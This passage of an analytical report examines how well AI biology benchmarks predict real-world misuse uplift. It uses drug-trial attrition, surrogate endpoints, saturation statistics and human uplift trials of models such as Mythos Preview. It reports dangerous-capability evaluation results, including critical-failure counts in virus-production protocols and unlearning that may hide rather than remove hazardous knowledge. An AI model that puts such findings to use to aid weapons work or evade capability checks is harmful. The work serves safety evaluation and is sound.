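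If AI drugs succeed at only the average rate in Phase 2, they keep their lead from Phase 1 but do not add to it. At BIO's rates, of 100 ordinary drugs that enter Phase 1, 52 reach Phase 2 and 15 reach Phase 3. If 75 of 100 AI drugs reach Phase 2 and then succeed at the ordinary rate of 28.9%, about 22 reach Phase 3. Roland makes the same point, arguing that the Phase 2 rate would fall if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase 1.

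In the *Cancer Treatment Reviews* count, about 78 of 100 AI drugs would pass Phase 1, but only 15 would pass both phases, the same number as for ordinary drugs. On these figures, AI drugs lose their whole early advantage by the end of Phase 2.

This count may not settle the question, because cancer drugs made up 57.3% of the group and fail more often in Phase 2 than other drugs do. The rate would also look too low if the analysis counted trials still running as failures, and Heffernan's summary doesn't make clear whether it did. The more optimistic figures have a similar problem. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported that 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies advance from Phase 2, against 29% across the industry. Heffernan traces a 45% figure to the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which based it on 46 programmes, roughly half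 of them still running.

Few AI drugs have advanced far enough to show clearly how many survive each stage of testing. IntuitionLabs describes an analysis, presented at a 2026 cancer conference, that found 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1, but only eight had completed Phase 2. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies apply the AI label both to drugs for which AI helped with a single step and to those for which it drove the entire discovery process. Many of the reported outcomes come from the companies themselves.

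#### Individual drugs

Individual drugs have had mixed results. Recursion ended work on its drug REC-994 in May 2025 because patients' long-term results looked no different from the natural course of their disease. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics had identified with AI, never got past an early-stage trial.

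The most encouraging efficacy result so far comes from rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the target and the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. But the trial was designed mainly to check safety, and the groups were small. A Phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026, and its main results are not due before late 2029.

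Whether any AI-discovered drug has been approved depends on how "AI-discovered" is defined. In September 2026 the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a cancer drug that Relay Therapeutics discovered on a platform combining machine learning with laboratory experiments. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November, still lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. It lists zasocitinib as the closest, with a decision due in early 2027, although people also dispute whether that drug counts as AI-discovered.

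AI has so far improved the early stages of drug development more clearly than the stage where most drugs fail. KSL reports that, according to the consultancy McKinsey, spending on AI also goes mainly to tasks it already does well, such as designing molecules, and less to the main bottlenecks, such as proving that a drug works.

### Designs made on a computer

Computational design is another pipeline with an easy early stage and a harder later one. A model proposes a molecule, a protein or a whole genome, and computer filters reject the designs that look unlikely to work. Researchers then build some of the rest and test them in a wet lab.

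Insilico Medicine and the University of Toronto used this approach to look for molecules that would block KRAS, a protein involved in many cancers. They ran part of their model on a quantum computer. Heffernan reports that this version did 21.5% better than the ordinary one at producing molecules that passed computer filters for stability and ease of manufacture. The team then made 15 compounds, and one bound to KRAS. The improvement on the filters is a computational result, much like a higher benchmark score. With only one success among 15 compounds, we can't tell whether the better filter results also meant better binding.

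Before researchers can test whether a designed protein binds to its target, cells must produce it, an additional step called expression. A binding rate therefore means little unless readers know whether the denominator is all the designs or only those that cells produced. If cells produced half of the designs and a fifth of those bound, one researcher could report a binding rate of 20% and another 10% for the same experiment.

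In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had helped design complete, working genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They used two models trained on genetic sequences, Evo 1 and Evo 2. Sixteen of the designs became phages that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. This is strong evidence that such models can design a working genome. However, Hindustan Times reports only how many worked, not how many were built and tested, so its report doesn't give a success rate. The number tested matters because 16 successes out of 20 would suggest a very reliable method, while 16 out of 20,000 would suggest that most of the work lay in the testing.

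A project can have a high chance of success even when each design has a low one. If each design had an independent one-in-15 chance of working, a team that tested 44 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. Similarly, nearly every compound fails in drug screening, but a company needs only one good drug. A project's chance of success depends on how many designs the team can build and test, and whether it can recognise one that works. Both depend on laboratory resources as well as on the model.

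### Where the comparison with AI testing breaks down

The drug figures show that similar early results can lead to very different final outcomes, and that an improvement at one stage may or may not persist at the next. They cannot supply conversion rates for AI misuse, because a drug that passes Phase 1 enters Phase 2 as the same molecule, whereas a model that passes a biology benchmark is next used by a person attempting to do something with its help. It would therefore make no sense to apply the 52% Phase 1 pass rate to models with high benchmark scores.

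Biological screening also differs from capability testing because it selects a few candidates and discards the rest. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* explains that each decision to continue or stop changes the mix of drugs that enters the next phase. A 59% success rate in Phase 3 applies only to drugs that have survived two rounds of selection, and an average compound from the original collection would do far worse. Capability tests don't select attackers this way, so people who want to misuse a model can try whether or not they have the skill for the later stages.

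Selection also limits what drug companies can learn about their own tests. Scannell and colleagues point out that compounds rejected early never reach human trials, so nobody finds out how many would have worked. AI researchers, by contrast, can give a low-scoring model to one group of volunteers and a high-scoring model to another, and see whether the difference in scores predicts a difference in what people achieve.

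Companies also drop many drugs for commercial, regulatory or safety reasons that would not stop an attacker, so drug approval rates understate how often the underlying science works. Wong and colleagues count a programme as a success at one phase only if the company chooses to start the next, so a drug that worked but looked unprofitable counts as a failure. The company Exscientia dropped one of its AI-assisted programmes after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that kind had limited effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. New drugs must also compete with cheap existing ones and be safe. Another company, Schrödinger, stopped a leukaemia drug in August 2025 after deciding that it had probably contributed to two deaths in a Phase 1 trial.

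Other differences suggest that an attacker would do worse than a drug company. Bilodeau cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Drug companies have trained staff, legal suppliers and well-equipped laboratories, and they can hire outside experts when something goes wrong. An individual working in secret would have few of these advantages and might fail at steps that are routine for a drug company. Nobody has measured the size of these opposing effects, so an approval rate of 8% or 14% can't be used as an upper or lower limit on an attacker's chances.

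## How well an early test can predict a later result

Drug approval rates don't carry over to AI misuse, but drug researchers have also studied the more general question of how closely an early test must track the final outcome to be useful. They call this closeness predictive validity and usually express it as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means that the test ranks every candidate correctly, while 0 means that its scores don't help predict the outcome. A test can be perfectly reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when someone repeats it, and still have low predictive validity because it measures the wrong thing.

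### Better tests against more testing

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of drug discovery to find out how much predictive validity matters. Each candidate in the model has a true value, such as how well it would work in patients, and only candidates above a certain true value would succeed. Nobody can see the true value in advance, so researchers give each candidate a test. Its score correlates with the true value to some degree, and only candidates with scores above a cut-off advance. The quality of the decision is then:

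positive predictive value = good candidates that advance ÷ all candidates that advance

The cut-off also determines how many candidates researchers have to test. If only the best one in 10,000 advances, they have to test about 10,000 for each one they take forward.

Suppose that 1% of candidates are good enough to succeed, and that true values and scores both follow a normal distribution, as in the main version of the model. The positive predictive values are then as follows.

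| Correlation between score and true value | Best 1 in 10,000 advances | Best 1 in 100,000 advances | Best 1 in 1,000,000 advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% | 79% |

With a correlation of 0.5, testing ten times as many candidates raises the share of good ones from 35% to 46%. Improving the correlation to 0.6 instead, without extra testing, raises the share to 52%. With a correlation of 0.1, even a hundredfold increase in testing makes almost no difference. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they studied. When good candidates were rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation often mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates, and sometimes more than a hundredfold one.

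Few people would notice such a change in practice, because, as Scannell and colleagues point out, researchers would need hundreds of samples to distinguish confidently between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. The number of compounds a machine can test is easy to count, and they suspect that drug companies therefore accepted less predictive tests in exchange for speed. In the 1930s, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds in living animals and were more productive than the vast searches around 2000, which tested activity against isolated targets.

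A series of mediocre tests doesn't easily make up for the lack of a good one. In one comparison, 10% of candidates were good enough and each test had a cut-off that 10% would pass. One test with a correlation of 0.9 required 14 candidates to find each good one. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 required 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 required 70. The single test also had a higher positive predictive value.

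Adding a second test can make decisions worse if it correlates strongly with the first test but only weakly with the true value. Among candidates with equal scores on the first test, a high score on the second then mostly reflects something the two tests share that is unrelated to success. Scannell and Bosley conclude that agreement with other tests does not make a test valid. The same applies to a new AI benchmark supported mainly by its agreement with older benchmarks.

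This model could also be applied to AI systems. The candidates would be the systems, the true value would be the uplift each one gives, and those with high scores would get stricter safeguards. The figures in the table would not apply, because they assume that only 1% of candidates are positive, and a much larger share of the newest systems may be dangerous. But the model still shows why running a weak benchmark on more systems, or adding more questions of the same kind, may achieve little.

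A test's predictive validity also depends on where people use it. Scannell and colleagues describe how cancer researchers spent decades testing drugs on fast-growing cells in dishes and mice. The drugs they found worked well against some rare, fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but had limited use against most others. The tests were valid for cancers that resembled the test cells. A benchmark of troubleshooting questions might predict how well a model helps with problems that people can describe in writing, but little about how well it helps with manual work.

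### An early signal that does predict success

Genetic evidence is one of the best-studied early signals in drug development. If people with an unusual version of the gene for a protein are more or less likely to have a disease, the protein probably plays a part in causing it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease against databases of such links. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without.

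Genetic evidence gave the smallest advantage in Phase 1 and usually the largest in Phases 2 and 3, the opposite of the pattern for AI-discovered drugs. It probably helps more in the later phases because it concerns the cause of the disease. An early signal is most useful when it is relevant to the stage where most candidates fail.

The advantage varied with the type of evidence. It was 3.7-fold for genes from a database of conditions that a change in a single gene can cause, where researchers can usually be confident which gene is responsible. For evidence from large surveys of common genetic variation, the advantage grew with researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene, but did not depend on how strongly the variant affected the disease.

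Most of this genetic evidence was found only after the drug programmes had begun, so there is some doubt about how well it can predict success. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether earlier genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene conditions.

A test can be a useful guide to which candidates are more likely to succeed even if most of the candidates it favours fail. If 10% of drug programmes without genetic support reached the market, a 2.6-fold advantage would mean a rate of 26% for programmes with it. The share can be much smaller when counting from genes instead of drugs already in trials. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of the 19 genes behind single-gene forms of the disease were targets of marketed drugs. Of 217 genes that surveys of common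 variation had identified before 2020, only one was the target of a marketed drug without also having single-gene evidence.

### Why changing the early measure may not change the outcome

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that replaces the outcome that matters to patients, such as tumour size in place of survival. A trial that uses one can be shorter and smaller, but its result is useful only if a treatment that improves the surrogate also improves the outcome. Genetic evidence does not have to meet this condition, because it is used to choose a drug target and not to measure whether a treatment works.

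The standard example of an early test failing to predict a later result is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are at greater risk of sudden death, and several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would save lives. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US heart institute, researchers first ran a pilot study of four drugs in 500 patients, then began enrolling patients in the full trial in 1987.

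The *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a trial in which investigators first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. They succeeded in 1,727 of 2,309 patients and randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the surrogate. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs raised the risk of death about 2.5-fold, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

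A surrogate can fail because it shares a cause with the outcome. A damaged heart may produce extra beats and also make sudden death more likely, so suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. A surrogate can also fail because the treatment affects the outcome without acting through the surrogate. In CAST, the drugs must have done some harm of their own, because otherwise the treated patients would have died at about the same rate as the others.

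AI developers face a similar problem when they try to make a model safer by lowering its score. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One method of removing this knowledge lowered models' WMDP scores while leaving most of their general ability intact. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cautions that lower scores do not show that the hazardous capability is gone. The knowledge may remain in a form that the questions no longer elicit. WMDP scores might therefore be a poor guide to the danger of a model altered in this way, even if they predict danger well among unaltered models.

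Training a model on questions like those in a biology benchmark could raise its score without making it more helpful to a novice.

#### How to validate a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of whether a surrogate can replace the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies it to the drug natalizumab for multiple sclerosis, with relapses in the first year as the surrogate and lasting disability at two years as the outcome. For relapses to qualify, four things must hold:

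1. The drug reduces disability.
2. The drug reduces relapses.
3. Relapses and disability correlate.
4. After adjustment for relapses, the drug has no further significant effect on disability.

The fourth condition matters most, because it requires the surrogate to capture the whole effect of the treatment. In CAST, the suppression of extra beats failed this condition badly, because it could not explain the drugs' large effect on deaths. But *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also hard to check in a single trial, because a small trial may miss a remaining effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that even a surrogate that meets all four conditions may not be a cause of the outcome, because the conditions don't account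 for causes the two share.

Statisticians therefore began comparing many trials, an approach that Marc Buyse and colleagues developed. Each trial measures the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the final outcome. If the trials with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome, researchers can use the surrogate to predict the outcome in a new trial of a similar treatment. This is stronger evidence than a correlation among patients, because it compares what happened when doctors changed the surrogate.

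By this standard, an AI benchmark would be a good surrogate if larger differences in score regularly came with larger differences in uplift. Showing this would take many trials across a wide range of models, but researchers have run only a few.

### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

A claim that a benchmark "correlates with real-world performance" can refer to models, tasks or people.

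| Correlation across | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Models | Do models with higher scores give people more uplift? |
| Tasks | Does a model succeed in practice at the same tasks it passes on the benchmark? |
| People | Do people who do well on the test also do well at practical work? |

A developer deciding how to treat a new model mainly needs to know how well early scores correlate with later results across models. Evidence about people can be misleading here. A person who can answer hard questions about virology experiments has usually spent years in a laboratory learning to do them, so a written test may predict their practical skill quite well. A language model learned its answers mainly from text, so the same score doesn't imply the same practical experience, let alone the ability to pass it on to a novice.

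#### Why most benchmarks agree with each other

Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on nearly all others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard, including four meant to resemble paid work. Across the 96 model configurations with scores for all twelve, every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores vary together. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

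This general factor makes it easy to predict one benchmark from others. A simple average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on the work-like ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The two results are not fully independent, because both use data from the same company, Artificial Analysis. But Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also found a dominant factor on a different leaderboard, where it seemed mostly to reflect model size.

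In Zhu's data, release date alone explains about half of the variation in the factor. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If laboratory uplift also rose over time, a biology benchmark would probably correlate with it across several years of models, even if the benchmark's questions had no bearing on laboratory work. A mathematics benchmark might correlate with it too. To show that the biology questions themselves help predict uplift, researchers would have to compare models of similar general ability, or models released at about the same time.

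Models can also differ greatly on particular tests despite the general factor. *DEPART* (2026) studied reasoning benchmarks in several languages and found that a model's result on a specific benchmark typically differed by about 12 percentage points from the result predicted from its overall strength and the benchmark's difficulty. Models' overall strength typically varied by only about 6 points, so it would have been a poor guide to how a model did on any one of these benchmarks.

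All of these studies compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. Zhu notes that this leaves open whether the scores predict performance on realistic, independently assessed professional work. Some safety measures may not predict even a closely related computer-based measure. For example, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that models' tendency to refuse requests poorly predicted the functional-risk scores of the protein sequences they generated.

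### How saturation weakens prediction

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark bunch together near the top. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart and their scores are close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the best models are indistinguishable but their scores are still well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

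They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. It is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation, when the gap is half its standard error, and about 0.02 when the gap is twice its standard error. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed saturation, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Having experts write or select the test questions seemed to help prevent saturation, but keeping the questions private did not.

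The exact count depends on a debatable choice about how to calculate uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. A test with 400 questions therefore counts as having 20, which makes it harder to tell models apart. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category on the five-category saturation scale.

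Saturation weakens prediction because a correlation depends on how widely scores vary. Suppose benchmark scores and uplift have a correlation, r, of 0.8 across all models from the past five years, but the scores of the newest models are only a quarter as spread out. If nothing else about the relationship changes, the correlation among the newest models is:

r × k ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × k²), where k is the new spread divided by the old one

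With these figures, the correlation falls from 0.8 to about 0.32. The benchmark would still distinguish a new model from one released five years ago, but it would be a poor guide to which of two new models gives more help. The problem is worse near the maximum score, because two models that both answer nearly every question correctly could differ greatly in abilities that only harder questions would detect.

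The last few percentage points may also reflect faults in the benchmark. In a review of coding evaluations, OpenAI found that automatic tests can be too strict, because their writers meant them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. A model that fails such a test may still have solved the problem. When most of the remaining failures come from overly strict tests, a higher score no longer shows greater ability.

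### A case with both ends measured

Software offers a rare chance to compare a benchmark result with a later judgment of the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes automatic tests. In an actual project, the maintainers would also have to accept the code before it went into the software. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 pieces of code written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers were not told who or what had written the code.

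Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. METR therefore also gave them human-written code that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of it. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI-written code that had passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected code had poor style, but some broke other parts of the software or did not solve the problem.

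Maintainers did not always accept more solutions from models with higher benchmark scores. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many more solutions passed the automatic tests, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly changed. Most of the improvement was in code that now worked but was not good enough to use. Across all five models, acceptance seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result is weak and mostly disappears among models that were the best of their time.

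The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their code after comments from maintainers. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and newer models may do better. The "half" figure comes from one benchmark and three software projects, so it does not justify halving a biology score.

Failing the tests was much more informative than passing them, since code that passed could still be unusable. METR had maintainers review a small sample of failed code covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. A failure was therefore strong evidence that the code was unusable.

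### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Tests for dangerous capabilities can have the same asymmetry. What a result says about a model depends on how often dangerous and harmless models would each produce it. Bayes' rule gives the change in the odds:

odds of danger after the result = odds before × (share of dangerous models with this result ÷ share of harmless models with this result)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, meaning they would give novices substantial uplift. The pass mark is reached by 98% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones.

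| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 98 | 90 | 52% |
| Fail | 2 | 810 | 0.25% |

Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Failing the test lowers that chance to 0.25%, which is low enough to be reassuring. Passing raises it to 52%, which still leaves a 48% chance that the model is harmless. The test is therefore much better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. This is consistent with the test measuring knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be dangerous.

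Now suppose that general progress has made all models better at answering questions, so that 90% of harmless models also pass.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 98 | 810 | 11% |
| Fail | 2 | 90 | 2.2% |

A pass now raises the estimate only from 10% to 11%, because almost every model passes. A fail is rare and less reassuring than before, because fewer harmless models fail and the two dangerous ones make up a larger share of those that do. The test has become less informative because more harmless models now pass it, while the dangerous models' results have stayed the same.

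If a 10% chance of danger already called for precautions, a pass on a saturated benchmark like this one doesn't remove the need for them. Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has taken precautions without first establishing that a model was dangerous. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the model reached the alert threshold and the company took precautions.

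#### When a low score is less reassuring

Failing a test rules out danger only if dangerous models rarely fail it. This depends partly on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose poor prompting or missing tools caused 30% of the dangerous models in the first table to fail on the same test questions. The chance that a failing model was dangerous would then be 3.6% instead of 0.25%, about 14 times as high.

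Developers can also argue that a model adds little danger because it scores no higher than models already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a Meta model with three openly available ones on biology and chemistry tests, including WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, and finds that it consistently does no better. It also acknowledges that the tests don't cover every ability that could matter in real use. The comparison is less convincing on saturated tests, where a much more capable model could get the same score.

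#### Adding tests and raising the pass mark

If a second test had the same pass rates as in the first table, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, passing both would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 91%. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, the chance would stay at 52%. The true figure would lie between the two, because a general factor affects most benchmarks and the same harmless but broadly capable models are likely to pass several of them. A developer who treated ten biology benchmarks as ten separate pieces of evidence would therefore be too confident.

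Developers can also make a test harder by raising the pass mark. Suppose 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones then passed. A model that passed would have a 57% chance of being dangerous, slightly higher than with the original test, but a model that failed would have a 4.5% chance, about 18 times as high as before. A single pass mark can't be good at both ruling danger in and ruling it out. An easy test that nearly every dangerous model passes is better for ruling danger out, as long as harmless models still fail it. Ruling danger in requires a test that harmless models seldom pass, which usually means measuring something closer to the outcome.

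## From model scores to people answering questions with a model

Giving people a model and scoring their answers comes closer to measuring real-world uplift than scoring the model alone. The user can make a large difference to the score. On one set of molecular biology questions, a model working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. On a set about human pathogens, the two scores were almost equal.

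### A trial with eight sets of tasks

Both results come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere. The ten participants from non-scientific fields alternated between working with and without models, so differences in ability between people mattered less. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds to one condition, and these participants usually did a single coding task.

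Without models, people could still search the internet but had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. With models, they could use several leading systems from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and check one system's answers against another's. They could also request one long report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web.

The time limits were generous. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each question from VCT, LAB-Bench and two similar tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. They had up to four hours for each question from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields, and six hours for each question from World Class Biology, which asks research questions in several parts. They had five hours for each of the three coding tasks in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), and 13 hours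 for Long-Form Virology, a design problem in six parts.

Novices did better with models on seven of the eight task sets. The table gives three of the gains and the one exception.

| Task set | Without models | With models | Gain in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, one of three tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
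| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The first two rows cover 60 and 40 questions. The other two are less certain, because only about 15 people attempted each task.

On Long-Form Virology, the difference was small enough to be chance. A plausible explanation for the lack of any gain is that the researchers gave everyone the published paper on which the task was based, so people without models did not have to find it. When the researchers tested models alone, without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature. Much of the uplift on the other tasks may therefore have come from finding information, and it would be smaller for someone who already had the right documents.

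### A large ratio from a low starting point

Across all the tasks, novices with models gave 4.16 times as many right answers for each wrong one as novices without models (an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as high. Starting from 5%, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

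Large ratios are easier to reach from a low starting point. If novices had scored 50% without models, the same odds ratio would have taken them to 81%, a gain of 31 points instead of 12, but only 1.6 times the accuracy. In the table, VCT has the highest risk ratio but the smallest of the three gains in points. Forecasting how many people could do something requires the absolute rates, because a fourfold increase could mean going from 1 person in 100 to 4, or from 20 to 80.

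Strict scoring is one reason the rates were so low. Each question in VCT and the pathogen and molecular biology tests has between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement and no others. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Someone who judged nine out of ten statements correctly would score nothing. The researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. Answers from people with models needed fewer changes, so the gain does not depend on the all-or-nothing scoring.

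### Comparisons with experts and with models alone

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The three included VCT and the pathogen test, on which the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

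Models alone often did better than novices using them, but the size of the gap varied widely.

| Task set | Model alone | Novices with models | Novices' score ÷ model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 25.3% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 60.5% | 42.2% | 0.70 |
| Human pathogens | 41.1% | 41.3% | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.1% | 27.8% | 1.32 |

The last column gives a conversion rate from the model's score to the user's. The rate is crude, partly because the pathogen row uses the average of several models and the Humanity's Last Exam row uses the best one. But the rates differ so much that no single rate could forecast users' scores from a model's benchmark score.

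The result for Humanity's Last Exam is the least reliable of the four. The score of 27.8% is consistent with five correct answers out of 18. The researchers stopped this part early because a few participants had found test questions posted online.

### Trials of written plans

Question sets test separate parts of a project. In other trials, people write a complete plan or laboratory protocol and experts grade it. The first such trials found little effect. In a 2024 study for RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest compared attack plans from 36 people, ranging from novices to experts. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.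 Neither increase was statistically significant.

Anthropic found more uplift in 2025, when it had novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The results contributed to its decision to apply AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4. But the company had reported in March of that year that even the novices' best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail.

To test Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no experience of weapons or defence work. They had 16 hours to write a protocol for making a virus that is difficult to produce, though the method was already in the scientific literature. Twelve used a version of the model without its safeguards, and six had only the internet. Graders marked the protocols on a 96-point scale. The average score was 64% of the maximum with the model and 37% with the internet alone.

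That is a ratio of 1.7. In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high as their control group, although their protocols contained more serious errors than those written with Mythos Preview. The two trials had different control groups and slightly different conditions, so the lower ratio does not show that the newer model helped less.

#### Why a partial score is not a chance of success

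The grading scheme also includes 18 critical-failure gates, each for a mistake that would by itself make the procedure fail, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that a protocol has a 64% chance of working. Anthropic also gave the task to Mythos Preview working alone, with extra tools.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
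| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Every protocol had at least two critical failures. The biologists with Mythos Preview avoided about 76% of the possible failures on average, but a protocol with even one would not work as written.

A simplified calculation shows how much the two measures can differ. If every gate were equally difficult and independent of the rest, Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 failures would give a 0.7% chance of passing all 18, and Opus 4.6's average of 6.6 would give a 0.03% chance. A flawless protocol would be about 27 times as likely with Mythos Preview, but still unlikely. The real gates are probably neither equally difficult nor independent, and someone in a laboratory might notice a mistake and correct it. A flawless protocol might also fail in practice, since the work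 is difficult even for experts.

#### The same model on benchmarks and in the trial

Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's thresholds for two kinds of automated test but not the one for this trial. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80, and 57.4% on VCT, where the threshold was the experts' average. In the trial, the biologists averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the threshold was fewer than 1.8. The model scored well above the experts on virology questions but did not enable trained biologists to write a workable protocol.

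Changes in benchmark scores did not consistently match changes in users' errors. Mythos Preview scored only two or three points higher than Opus 4.6 on the long virology tasks and nine points higher on VCT, but its users made about a third fewer critical errors. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5. However, the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three. Each group also had about ten people, so some of the difference may be chance.

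Anthropic ran a second trial in which ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plan could work. No plan scored highly on both, and the graders saw little change from earlier models.

#### The latest models

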